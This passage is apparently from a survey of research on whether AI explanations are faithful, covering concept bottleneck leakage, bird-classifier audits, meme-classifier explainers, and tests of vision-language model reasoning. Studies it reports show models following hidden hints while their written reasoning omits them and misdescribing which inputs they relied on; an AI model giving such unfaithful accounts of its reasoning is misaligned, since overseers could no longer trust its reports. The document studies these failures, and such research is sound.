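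Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.96 and 0.94, but a long list of yes-or-no answers can still identify an input. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the rounded scores for even a modest number of meaningless concepts, defined by random divisions of the input space, captured a surprising amount about the digits.

### Why training allows it

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. The concept loss requires each score to encode its concept, but nothing penalizes the score for encoding other information. In principle, one score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

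They add a penalty for this. In its simplest form, for yes-or-no concepts, the training loss becomes

L_Y + β L_C + γ Σ (sⱼ − tⱼ)²

where sⱼ is the score for concept j before conversion to a probability, and tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty pulls all the scores for "present" toward one value and all the scores for "absent" toward another. Leaked information needs variation around those values, and a larger γ leaves less of it.

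One of their tests used computer-generated pictures of an object in a room. The model had to name the object's shape, but the concepts described other properties. An ordinary concept bottleneck model was 100% accurate. With the strongest penalty, accuracy fell to 30%, not much better than guessing among four shapes, so nearly all of the original accuracy came from leakage. With a weak penalty, accuracy was still 100%, which suggests that a small leak can be enough to identify the shape. The ordinary model's scores also reduced the uncertainty about the scene's orientation by about 21%, although orientation was neither a concept nor useful for the label.

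Experiments by Tapli and colleagues show how little the names can matter. To test their point about stacked linear layers, they replaced sensible concepts with terms from Roman law or random strings such as "hboxpfschan" in models that classify photographs into 100 categories. The linear model's accuracy stayed above 85%. In a version with a nonlinear step in the concept layer, random strings lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points, which would still leave it at about 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. The nonlinear step is a clear improvement because it makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts, but it doesn't ensure that the scores mean what their names suggest.

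### An audit of bird classifiers

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of failure on the field's standard test, CUB, the set of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. Reported accuracy at naming the species is commonly over 70%, and they examined how much of it the concepts can account for.

The answer depends on the concept labels, which come in two versions. In the original dataset, one crowd worker marked what was visible in each photograph. To reduce errors, Koh and colleagues replaced these labels with a majority vote for each species, so every photograph of a species has the same labels. The versions agree on only about 82% of photograph–concept pairs. They may differ because a leg is hidden behind a branch, or because the males and females of a species have different colors. The workers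 also made mistakes, such as marking tail concepts as present in a photograph that showed only the head.

Saralajew and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to predict the species from each photograph's concept labels alone. The best was 37.5% accurate, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The concepts are therefore informative, but they support only about half the accuracy reported for concept models.

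This figure is a reference point that a model may legitimately exceed. A label records only whether a beak is curved, while a photograph shows how curved it is, and a model can use that extra detail. Errors in the labels also lower the figure. Still, a gap of more than 30 points needs an explanation.

To find out where the extra accuracy came from, the researchers first tested whether the models bypassed the concept scores that a user sees. They trained a linear probe to predict the species from those scores alone. If the probe does much worse than the model, the model is probably using other information. They tested an ordinary concept bottleneck model and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector of 16 numbers as well as a visible score. The embedding model's label predictor receives the vectors, so they can carry information that the score doesn't show.

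| Model | Concept labels used in training | Model's own accuracy | Probe on visible scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding | per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding | per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |

In the first row, 15 points of accuracy can't be recovered from the visible scores. A weak probe is unlikely to be the reason, because the same kind of probe reached 68.6% when given the hidden vectors. The concept embedding model's predictions therefore rely considerably on information that its explanation doesn't show.

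The ordinary model has only a small gap, possibly because its label predictor was trained together with the rest of the network. But its visible scores contain far more information about the species than they should. In the second row, predicting the species from these scores gives 57% accuracy, compared with 37.5% from the human labels they are supposed to predict, even though the scores match those labels only about 80% of the time.

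Rounding hardly matters in the last two rows. When every photograph of a species has identical concept labels, the list of zeros and ones is almost a species code. A model can recognize the species by any means and then fill in the concepts that go with it, so it could get every concept right without using the beak.

This may also explain why, on the same birds, even the strongest penalty used by Almudévar and colleagues lowered accuracy only from 77.6% to 73.5%. Their concept accuracy of about 96% suggests that they used the species-level labels. If so, the penalty pulled the scores toward values that already identified the species, so it couldn't remove that information.

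### Looking at one patch at a time

Saralajew and colleagues then investigated where the species information in the scores came from. They built several models that differed in how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. They trained all of them on species-level labels, using photographs cropped around the bird and scaled to 224 × 224 pixels. A separate probe predicted the species from the finished scores, so none of the models could bypass the scores.

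| What one score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| One patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| One patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| One patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Restricting each score to a 33-pixel patch lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only 5. Most of the information the probe used was therefore unnecessary for predicting the concepts correctly. Joint training with the label loss restored some of that information, raising species accuracy from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell to 71%.

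Some of the 29 points may be legitimate, because judging a bird's shape or size requires seeing more than a small patch. The patch-based network may also be weaker in other ways, and Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that changing the network may change more than its field of view. They also note that 43% is close to the 37.5% reference, but that comparison mixes two kinds of label. With per-photograph labels, the 33-pixel model reached only 25%.

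Working with patches also let the researchers see exactly which part of the photograph produced each score. With species-level labels, the patch was close to the right body part for 80% of head and bill concepts, but only 21% of wing concepts and 1% of tail concepts. The model often scored wing and tail concepts from the head, because a bird's head is a good clue to its species and the species determines all the labels. With per-photograph labels, the figures rose to 39% for wings and 8% for tails but fell to 59% for the head, so tail concepts were still rarely based on the tail.

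### Hiding the evidence

The patch test doesn't work on a concept embedding model because its scores depend on the whole photograph. The researchers instead blurred the body part that a concept refers to and ran the model again. If the score for "yellow wing" depends on the wing, blurring the wing should lower it.

Blurring the relevant part of the image lowered the first model's concept scores by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, so a user watching the concept scores would have seen almost no change in them while the label changed. The 33-pixel model's scores fell by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, 0.355 more than with random blurring. The two scales aren't comparable, but the 33-pixel model's scores clearly responded more to the relevant part than to a random one.

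The 0.034 is less surprising given the training labels. This model learned from species-level labels, which mark "yellow wing" as present even in photographs where the wing is hidden. It was therefore trained to give a high score whether or not the wing is visible, while a user would take the score to mean that the model had detected a yellow wing in the photograph. The 19.4% is harder to interpret because a blurred patch makes a photograph unusual, and the main results don't include how often random blurring changed the species. Some of the changes might be due to the unusual image rather than the missing body part.

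The audit covers one dataset of birds, and Saralajew and colleagues warn against treating its figures as estimates for concept models in general. They tested a precondition for useful corrections, that a concept's score tracks the concept it names, but not whether correcting the concepts helps. If the "curved beak" score tracks the species rather than the beak, a user who examines the beak and changes the score is giving the label predictor a number that means something different from what it learned.

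### Are the listed concepts even correct?

Concept accuracy can also be high simply because most concepts are absent from any one image. Suppose there are 100 possible concepts and 5 are present in a photograph. A model that lists 5 absent concepts and omits the 5 present ones makes 10 mistakes, so its concept accuracy is 90%, even though every reason it gives the user is false.

In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) therefore argue for measuring precision, the share of the concepts marked as present that really are present. In the example, precision is zero. Their Clarity score combines precision with the accuracy of the final label and with sparsity, which is high when the model uses only a few concepts for each image. They tested several designs that limit the number of concepts, and found that models often sacrificed precision for accuracy by using concepts that helped to distinguish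 the labels but weren't in the picture. Models with similar accuracy differed markedly in how much they used such concepts.

In a user study, Clarity matched participants' trust more closely than the usual measures did. But trust only indicates that an explanation is plausible, and precision can't establish that it is faithful either. A model can identify a bird's species from its head and correctly list "yellow wing" without using the wing, and its precision for that concept would be perfect. Low precision is still good evidence that something is wrong with an explanation.

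### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Concept lists are almost always incomplete, because labeling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. If "scales" isn't on the list, a model that uses only the listed concepts will have trouble recognizing reptiles. A model with an incomplete list must either get the missing information some other way or be too inaccurate to use.

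He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let X be the input, Y the label, C the correct values of the listed concepts, and R the part of the concept layer that stays the same when a user corrects a concept. The first condition, sufficiency, is

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another once C is known. In words, R contains everything useful in the input that the listed concepts leave out. The second condition, localization, requires that what a listed concept reveals about the label be in the part that does change when a user corrects it. To encourage both, he adds a term to the training loss that measures the label error after every listed concept has been set to its correct value. The model then has to be accurate when it receives corrections.

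He tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A model restricted to those concepts was 47.6% accurate. A model that also had 500 unnamed numbers, trained with the extra term, was 73.3% accurate, and its concept scores were about as good as the restricted model's. Correcting its concepts raised its accuracy, which had not happened in a similar model without the extra term. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the two models' label predictors. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two restricted models trained from different random starting points. Without the extra term, only 2.0 were the same.

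This is good evidence that leakage and useful corrections can coexist, but weaker evidence that the leaky model's explanation is as good. Hundreds of smaller weights on unnamed numbers can together outweigh the top five, and something outside the 22 concepts must account for most of the 26-point difference in accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. That is true if explaining means giving all the reasons why a bird belongs to a species. But if it means showing why the model chose a label, the listed concepts fully explain the step from concepts to label in a model that uses only them, even when the label is wrong. Someone who mainly wants to correct a model's mistakes might reasonably prefer the leaky one, but someone who has to justify a decision to the person it affects might not.

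*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that his two conditions, localization and sufficiency, don't guarantee that correcting a concept helps. Even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency is arbitrarily close to exact, a correction can increase the error by any amount.

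For example, suppose a model grading the knee X-rays from the previous section adds 1 to its severity score for bone spurs, but its concept detector misses the spurs in a certain kind of image. Training may adjust the unnamed numbers so that they add the missing 1 in those images, and the model correctly predicts 2. If a radiologist then notices the spurs and corrects the concept, the model counts them twice and predicts 3.

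The extra training term covers only the case where a user has corrected every concept, but real users will check a few out of perhaps hundreds. Verghese and colleagues found that the term reduced harm when all concepts were corrected but didn't reliably prevent it after partial corrections. They added a second term that penalizes any rise in error as corrections accumulate, and reported that the two terms together substantially reduced the harm without making the concepts or labels less accurate.

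### Modules and selected words

In modular networks, too, a step may not do what its name describes. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020) tested networks for visual and textual reasoning and found that, with ordinary training, the modules' outputs did not match their names. Changes to the training made the modules much more faithful with little loss in performance. The named steps in such a network can therefore be made meaningful, but someone has to train for that and check each module, because a correct final answer doesn't show that the steps worked as named.

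*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes select-then-predict models, in which a selector passes only the words it chooses to the predictor. These models give a firmer guarantee than concept embedding models that the prediction rests on what is shown, because they have no hidden vector that can carry information from the rest of the input to the predictor.

However, the guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector still has access to the whole input. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) gives an example in which the selector determines the label. It passes on the first word of a text if the label should be positive and the first two words if it should be negative. For the skunk caption, "love" would signal "harmless" and "love the" would signal "mean", so the predictor would only have to count the words. The model could be highly accurate, and its label would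 depend only on the selected words, but those words wouldn't explain why the meme was mean. *This Reads Like That* (2023) reports that Jacovi and Goldberg call such selections "Trojan explanations".

A code this crude would be easy to spot, but a selector could use a subtler one. It could include "today" only when it had already classified the input as "mean", and the selection would look quite natural. Training the selector and predictor together makes this more likely, because a shared code helps both. The two-stage method in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* removes that incentive by finishing the selector's training before the predictor's begins. A code is still possible, as in the word-counting example, where the predictor also learns only after the selector is fixed.

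Jacovi and Goldberg propose instead to predict from the whole text first, then add words to the selection until those words alone produce the same prediction. This checks that the selection is sufficient, but the original prediction may have depended on words outside it.

### What about models that read both?

Most of this evidence comes from models with one kind of input. The digit experiments, the bird audit, Clarity and the benign-leakage experiments all used images or artificial data, and the word-counting selector takes only text. The modular networks for visual reasoning are closest to a meme classifier because they take a picture and a sentence about it, but their task is to reason about what the picture shows.

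Leakage can happen in more ways in a meme classifier. The concept layer usually receives the image and text vectors joined together, so a score that should depend only on the caption can also depend on the picture. In the skunk example, the score for "caption remarks on a smell" could rise slightly whenever the picture makes the caption an insult, just as the score for "fur" rose slightly for cats. The label predictor would then appear to combine two simple concepts, even though one of their scores already reflected whether the picture and caption together make an insult, which is the hard part of the decision.

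Benign confounders allow a direct test. If roses replace the skunk and the caption stays the same, the score for "caption remarks on a smell" should not change. If it falls from 0.92 to 0.88 and the label changes too, a developer can restore the old score and rerun only the label predictor. If the label changes back, the prediction depended on information about the picture in a score meant to describe the caption. The test does not cover a concept such as "caption becomes an insult beside this picture", which should change when the picture does. To check such a concept, people must label it for each pairing of picture and caption.

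## Do reasons written in sentences match what the model did?

A sentence can explain how the parts of a meme work together, which highlights and lists of concept scores leave out. For example, "The caption is an insult because the animal is a skunk" connects the caption to the image. But a language model can write a convincing sentence for almost any label, so a written reason's plausibility is especially weak evidence that it is faithful.

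In some systems, a classifier produces the label and a second model writes reasons for it. Sammani (2022), in *NLX-GPT*, objected that the two models are independent, so the explanation is disconnected from the reasoning behind the answer. In other systems, a vision-language model writes out its reasoning and then gives its own label. Only this second arrangement could count as prediction through explicit steps, because the model has its own sentences as input when it computes the label. If the same model gives the label first and the reasons afterward, the explanation is post-hoc.

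### Reasons for a finished classifier

CAuSE, the method that Bandyopadhyay and colleagues developed, tries to reconnect the second model to the classifier. Training leaves the classifier's encoder and head unchanged and adds four parts:

1. A small network converts c, the encoder's output, into the first input of GPT-2, so GPT-2 starts from the classifier's hidden state and never receives the meme itself.
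2. GPT-2 learns to write a label and a reason, such as "offensive because it promotes harmful stereotypes". At each position in the sentence, it gives a score to every word in its vocabulary.
3. An aggregator adds up these word scores over all the positions and converts the totals into a vector the same size as c.
4. A copy of the classifier's head predicts a label from that vector, and training penalizes any difference from the original head's output.

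The copy can match the original's labels while working differently, so training also swaps neuron values between inputs. The software runs one meme through the original head and records the values of a random 20% of its neurons. It then runs a second meme through that head with the recorded values substituted, which produces a mixed output. It makes the same swap in the copied head, and training makes the two mixed outputs more similar. Another loss term keeps the weights of the two heads similar. After training, users need only the first small network and GPT-2.

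Nobody knows the classifier's real reasons, so GPT-2 has to learn from explanations that come from elsewhere. People wrote the explanations for two datasets of photographs. For Hateful Memes, GPT-4o explained why the offensive memes are offensive, and annotators edited about half of its explanations in the test set. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues train on these explanations only where the classifier's label was correct. Even then, an explanation of why a meme is offensive may have little to do with why the classifier labeled it offensive.

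### The CCMR score

The researchers measure faithfulness with CCMR, short for "counterfactual consistency via multimodal representation". It tests whether the explainer follows the classifier to a different label. For each meme, the software finds the most similar test meme to which the classifier gives another label. It then searches for a change ν to the first meme's hidden state that produces this other label:

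C₁(c + ν) = C₁(c′)

Here C₁ is the classifier's head and c′ is the other meme's hidden state. The explainer receives c + ν, and CCMR is the F1 score of its labels against the classifier's new labels. An altered hidden state can be off-distribution for GPT-2, which then often writes text with no label. The researchers therefore also report a composite score, the harmonic mean of CCMR and the share of usable outputs.

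These are the results on Hateful Memes for two classifiers, one that fuses CLIP's image and text vectors by a method called MFB and one based on FLAVA, another pretrained image-and-text model:

| Classifier | Explainer's training | CCMR | Usable outputs | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP+MFB | example sentences only | 83 | 10% | 18 |
| CLIP+MFB | sentences and label matching | 68 | 6% | 11 |
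| CLIP+MFB | full CAuSE | 55 | 50% | 53 |
| FLAVA | example sentences only | 36 | 2% | 4 |
| FLAVA | sentences and label matching | 35 | 64% | 45 |
| FLAVA | full CAuSE | 50 | 17% | 25 |

For CLIP+MFB, the composite rises from 18 to 53 entirely because GPT-2 produces usable output five times as often. CCMR falls from 83 to 55, and guessing between two equally common labels would give about 50. The results are reversed for FLAVA, where full CAuSE has the higher CCMR but the version without neuron swaps has the higher composite because it produces far more usable text.

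Across four classifiers and three datasets, full CAuSE had the best composite score in 10 of 12 comparisons, all from runs with a single random seed. This is reasonable evidence that the extra training helps the explainer match the classifier's label. On unaltered memes, the extra training had almost no room to improve the match, since the version trained only on example sentences already matched CLIP+MFB's labels with an F1 of 99.

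### The label and the reason

CCMR compares labels, so it would give the same score to "offensive because it demeans women" and "offensive because of the lettering". For one antisemitic meme, CAuSE matched VisualBERT's label but wrote that the meme promoted negative stereotypes about Muslims. GPT-2 may have filled in the wrong group, or VisualBERT may have confused the two groups. CCMR can't show whether the explanation is wrong or accurately describes a mistake by the classifier.

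Training has the same gap, because the copied head receives only the totals of the word scores, not the sentence. GPT-2 scores about 50,000 vocabulary items at each position, and the reader sees only one. Information about the label could therefore pass through small differences in the scores of words that never appear in the sentence, much as the difference between 0.96 and 0.94 for "fur" could distinguish "cat" from "dog".

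The theorem that Bandyopadhyay and colleagues offer in support of their method strengthens this worry. They prove that, in an idealized case with two neurons, training makes the aggregator's vector equal to the classifier's hidden state. If this also holds for a real network, the copied head receives the same input as the original head and will behave identically, even if GPT-2's sentence gives a false reason. The CCMR score might not depend on the sentence either, because the printed algorithm takes the explainer's label from the copied head, although the written definition takes it from GPT-2.

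In the most persuasive example for CAuSE, the classifier was asked about a photograph, "Is a storm going on?", and answered yes. The explainer trained only on example sentences wrote "the answer is in the sky above the clouds", while CAuSE wrote "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues think CAuSE's answer may have exposed a shortcut in the classifier. This suspicion is useful and easy to test by running the classifier on a color version of the photograph or on a sunny scene in black and white, but they report no such test, so CAuSE's explanation remains a hypothesis.

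Two annotators rated 150 explanations from 1 ("poor") to 5 ("excellent"). CAuSE averaged 2.49 for giving a coherent justification of the classifier's label, and the simplest version averaged 2.29. CAuSE scored slightly lower on fluency, with 2.79 against 3.09. Both versions' ratings are mediocre. The annotators could not know what the classifier had used to choose the label, so the ratings mostly measure how plausible the explanations sounded.

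One other test does assess the content of the reasons. A multimodal language model ranked the three versions' explanations by how well they fitted VisualBERT's label and LIME highlights. On Hateful Memes, CAuSE scored 1.08 and the other two scored 0.98 and 0.93. A three-way tie would give each version 1. CAuSE's advantage is small, and any error in the highlights would affect the scores.

Another design extracts the reason from the classifier before using a language model. In *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, Wojciechowski, Lango and Dusek identify a classifier's influential neurons and the image regions where those neurons respond. They record this in a structured description, which a language model turns into sentences. The method covers only images, but readers can compare the sentences with the description to separate errors in the analysis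 from errors in the writing.

### Reports about missing medical tests

*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) measured both kinds of error. Its model predicted whether patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. The inputs were tables of measurements from scans and other tests, not images and text. For 307 patients with complete records, Kamalov hid the results of every combination of four costly tests, then restored them to see how the prediction changed. Four language models turned the Shapley values for 40 of the patients into 51,200 short reports for physicians.

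The attributions contained errors before any language model put them into words. Depending on how the software filled in missing values, missing tests received 12% to 23% of the total attribution, and 28% to 45% when all four were missing. The results also depended on the baseline. One way of filling in values appeared to give missing tests no attribution, but only because its stand-in values matched the baseline. With another baseline, missing tests received 18%.

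The reports introduced further errors. Without special instructions, three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) acknowledged 48% of the missing tests. When the prompt named the missing tests, the share rose to 88%. Their statements about whether obtaining a missing test would change the prediction were right only 27% to 41% of the time. Kamalov then used software to compare each statement with what happened when he restored the test, and to return the wrong ones for revision. Accuracy rose to 69% for the open-weight models and 99.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

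This is a large improvement, but the software could correct the statements only because it had the hidden results, which don't exist for a patient who has never had the scan. The checking also did not improve statements about whether a measurement raised or lowered the predicted risk. For the open-weight models, 86% to 88% of these statements matched the Shapley values under every set of instructions. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, at least 99.9% matched, so it described the attributions accurately, including those that gave credit to missing tests.

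### Writing the reasoning first

Suppose a vision-language model writes, "The caption praises a smell, but the animal is a skunk, so this is an insult", and then outputs "mean". The sentence is now an input to the label, but the model still has the picture and the caption and can compute the label from them alone. A concept bottleneck model at least restricts the label predictor to the concept layer.

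In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that text-only models could follow a misleading hint in the prompt and then write reasoning that never mentioned it. That test is somewhat dated because newer models follow such hints less often, though they still do sometimes. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, put hints for a wrong answer in both the image and the text. A model listed as gpt-6-luna chose that answer on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity, and never mentioned a hint. On 48 questions about recolored photographs, it never chose the suggested answer.

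A model can also mention a hint and still follow it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues used 50 questions about colored polygons that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered correctly without hints. When marks in the image pointed to a wrong answer, the model chose it 44 times and didn't mention the marks in 40 of those cases. With a written hint added, it chose the wrong answer 49 times, but only 6 of those explanations mentioned no hint. In 35 of the 49 cases the model mentioned only the written hint, so a reader couldn't tell from the explanation that the image contained one too.

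Another way to test written reasoning is to replace it and see whether the label changes. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tried this on 50 recolored photographs with misleading hints:

| Text supplied to Qwen2.5-VL before its final answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning, written with the hints present | 3 |
| Its own reasoning, written without hints | 30 |
| Only the answer it had given without hints | 38 |
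| The reasoning written without hints, with the answer removed | 1 |

The last two rows suggest that the model mostly copied the answer stated in the reasoning, although the first two make the reasoning look very important. The edited reasoning was fairly generic, so a more informative text might have helped. But if the label changes when someone edits the reasoning, that isn't enough to show that the model used the argument in it.

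In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to remove one object from each of several thousand photographs, then ran eight vision-language models on both versions. If removing a backpack greatly changes the answer's probability, a faithful explanation should be more likely to mention the backpack. Their score is the correlation between the size of the change in probability and whether the explanation mentions the object.

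Reasoning written before the answer did worse than reasons written after it. The average correlations were 0.129 before versus 0.264 after on a task of judging whether a photograph supports a statement, and 0.200 versus 0.303 on general questions about photographs. Every model showed this difference on both datasets. This is some evidence against the idea that reasoning first makes an explanation part of the computation and therefore more faithful.

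However, some of the gap may be noise. As a control, the researchers had the editor redraw 500 pictures without removing anything. The answer probabilities of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, still shifted by an average of 0.079 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when it reasoned first, compared with 0.035 when it answered first. A model that reasons first writes new reasoning for each picture, and small differences in that text can change the answer. This would weaken the correlation even if each piece of reasoning were faithful. The score also counts any mention of the object, even in a routine description of the scene. Menzat and colleagues disabled the models' built-in reasoning modes where they could, so models that reason at length might do better or worse.

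### Can a model predict its own behavior?

In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) asked ten vision-language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for statements that could be checked exactly. Each model received one of two inputs, such as a film's plot summary without its poster. It chose the film's genres, predicted its answer if it also had the poster, and stated whether the summary was sufficient. The researchers then supplied the poster and compared the new answer with the prediction.

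With the film data, the models typically predicted that their answers would change in 9.6% of cases, but the answers changed in 70.1%. Across ten models, four tasks and two choices of missing input, the actual rate of change was higher than the predicted rate in 78 of 80 settings. In the other two, the missing input changed no answers. When a model stated that its input was insufficient, it was usually right, since the answer then changed in 77.6% of cases. But the models gave this warning for only 13.9% of the answers that changed.

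Models also misdescribed answers they had given with both inputs. These are the results for the films, where "sufficient" means that an input alone produces the same answer as the two together:

| Sufficient input | According to the model | When the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Plot summary only | 48.8% | 25.5% |
| Poster only | 8.3% | 16.9% |
| Either one | 28.6% | 19.6% |
| Neither alone | 14.3% | 38.0% |

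The last row is the most relevant to memes. Models needed both the image and the text far more often than their explanations indicated, so it is worth testing an explanation like "the caption alone makes this hateful" by pairing the caption with a different picture.

The size of the effect depends on the method. Any difference in the list of genres counted as a change, though a looser rule still gave a change rate of 62.9%. The prompt told models that repeating their answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Without this reminder, two models predicted changes in 32.0% of cases instead of 10.3%, still well below the actual rate. Asking for the report altered some answers, but the gap between predicted and actual changes remained when the researchers used the same prompt on both sides of the comparison.

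The models did better on 55 driving questions with images from six cameras, where annotators had marked which camera showed the answer. When a model's account pointed to one group of cameras, it was the right group 97.3% of the time, compared with 86.9% when the group was inferred from the model's behavior. The models could evidently locate the evidence, but an account that matches the evidence better than it matches the model's behavior may be plausible without being faithful.

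In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models state a rule for making a judgment and then checked whether the models followed it. The models systematically broke their own rules, while people followed theirs.

### Evidence that self-explanations help

The most favorable results come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Their idea is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. In one pair, for example, two heart patients might differ only in age and one other feature. Five language models acted as observers. Each saw the tested model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once with the model's explanation and once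 without. The score is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of observers' errors that explanations remove. For example, raising accuracy from 70% to 79% removes 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and every model's explanations helped on average. The conclusion was the same when observers read the model's reasoning instead of the explanation it wrote for users. These results, from ordinary, unaltered cases in real datasets, are strong evidence that self-explanations contain information about behavior.

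Any sensible explanation would produce part of the gain, so Mayne and colleagues also gave observers an explanation by a different model that had chosen the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those from other models. The other families showed smaller differences in the same direction. A model's own explanation is therefore somewhat more useful than another model's, but most of its usefulness seems to come from describing reasons that many models share.

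The gains also varied with the subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, had already found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the task. Some unpredictability is unavoidable because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises this objection to faithfulness tests based on single outputs. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness for Qwen3-32B. An observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 77.8%, compared with the actual 35.6%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

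The main experiments used tables turned into text, with no images, and measured an average. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve.

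## How does building in the steps change accuracy?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects the assumption that a black box makes fewer mistakes than a model a person can read. Developers usually choose black boxes because of this assumption. She argues that explaining black boxes after the fact perpetuates bad practice, and that developers should build readable models for serious decisions instead.

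She expects such a model to exist because many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Let L(f) be the error rate of a model f, let f* be the most accurate model available, and let ε be a difference too small to matter. The good models are then all those with

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

Researchers call this group the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same crime. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read. That isn't guaranteed, so the only way to find out is to look for one. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning never try.

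The same set can also contain models that nobody should use. If a collection of memes had few benign confounders, a classifier that responds to the words "love the way" might have about the same test accuracy as one that combines the words with the picture, but a developer who could read both models would know which to keep.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* argues against black boxes only for high-stakes decisions, where even one false positive or false negative may be too many. It expresses doubt that these decisions ever require a black box. It counts classifying images on the internet as low-stakes, which presumably includes much meme moderation but not diagnosing COVID-19 from a chest X-ray and a report.

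Rudin's argument is most convincing for tables of data. In a criminal-justice dataset, the columns are facts such as a defendant's age and number of earlier offenses, so a rule that uses three of them is short and readable. A color photograph of 224 × 224 pixels amounts to 150,528 columns, and none of them means anything alone. A short rule about the brightness of one pixel near the skunk's tail would be useless. To get a readable rule for memes, a developer first has to turn pixels and words into concepts, and in practice a neural network does that. Rudin includes computer vision among her applications, and her group developed ProtoPNet, the model that compares parts of birds, but it also needs an opaque encoder to make its comparisons. For images and text, the practical question is therefore how much accuracy a model loses when only its later steps are readable.

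### Hateful memes

Deshpande and Mani (2021) made an early attempt in *An Interpretable Approach to Hateful Meme Detection*, building a gradient-boosted decision tree and an LSTM-based model. They reported a test AUROC of 72.7 on Hateful Memes. AUROC is another name for AUC, given here in percent, so guessing scores 50. Black boxes of the time did considerably better, although the paper describes its result as comparable to the best transformers. *Hateful Memes Challenge* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports 76.5 for VisualBERT, 79.0 for UNITER, a similar transformer, and 80.3 for a combination of models. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (Lippe, Holla and colleagues, 2020) reports 80.5, which took fourth place in Facebook's competition.

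The interpretable approach scored about 4 to 8 points lower, and it may not have been much easier to understand. An LSTM is no easier to interpret than a transformer. A gradient-boosted model adds up the outputs of many small trees, often hundreds, so a person can list the features that matter most but can't easily follow a single decision.

Hee and Lee (2025), in *Demystifying Hateful Content*, use written text as the explicit step. In their system, IntMeme, a vision-language model writes a three-sentence interpretation of the meme without knowing the correct label. A text encoder turns the interpretation into one vector, and FLAVA turns the meme itself into another. A final layer predicts the label from the two vectors joined end to end. Hee and Lee also tested each channel alone, on 500 memes, and averaged the results over five random seeds:

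| What the final layer receives | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Meme only (FLAVA, a black box) | 78.5 | 70.3% |
| Interpretation only, written by InstructBLIP | 75.5 | 68.6% |
| Interpretation only, written by mPLUG-Owl | 77.3 | 68.2% |
| Meme and InstructBLIP's interpretation | 81.1 | 71.5% |
| Meme and mPLUG-Owl's interpretation | 81.5 | 71.5% |

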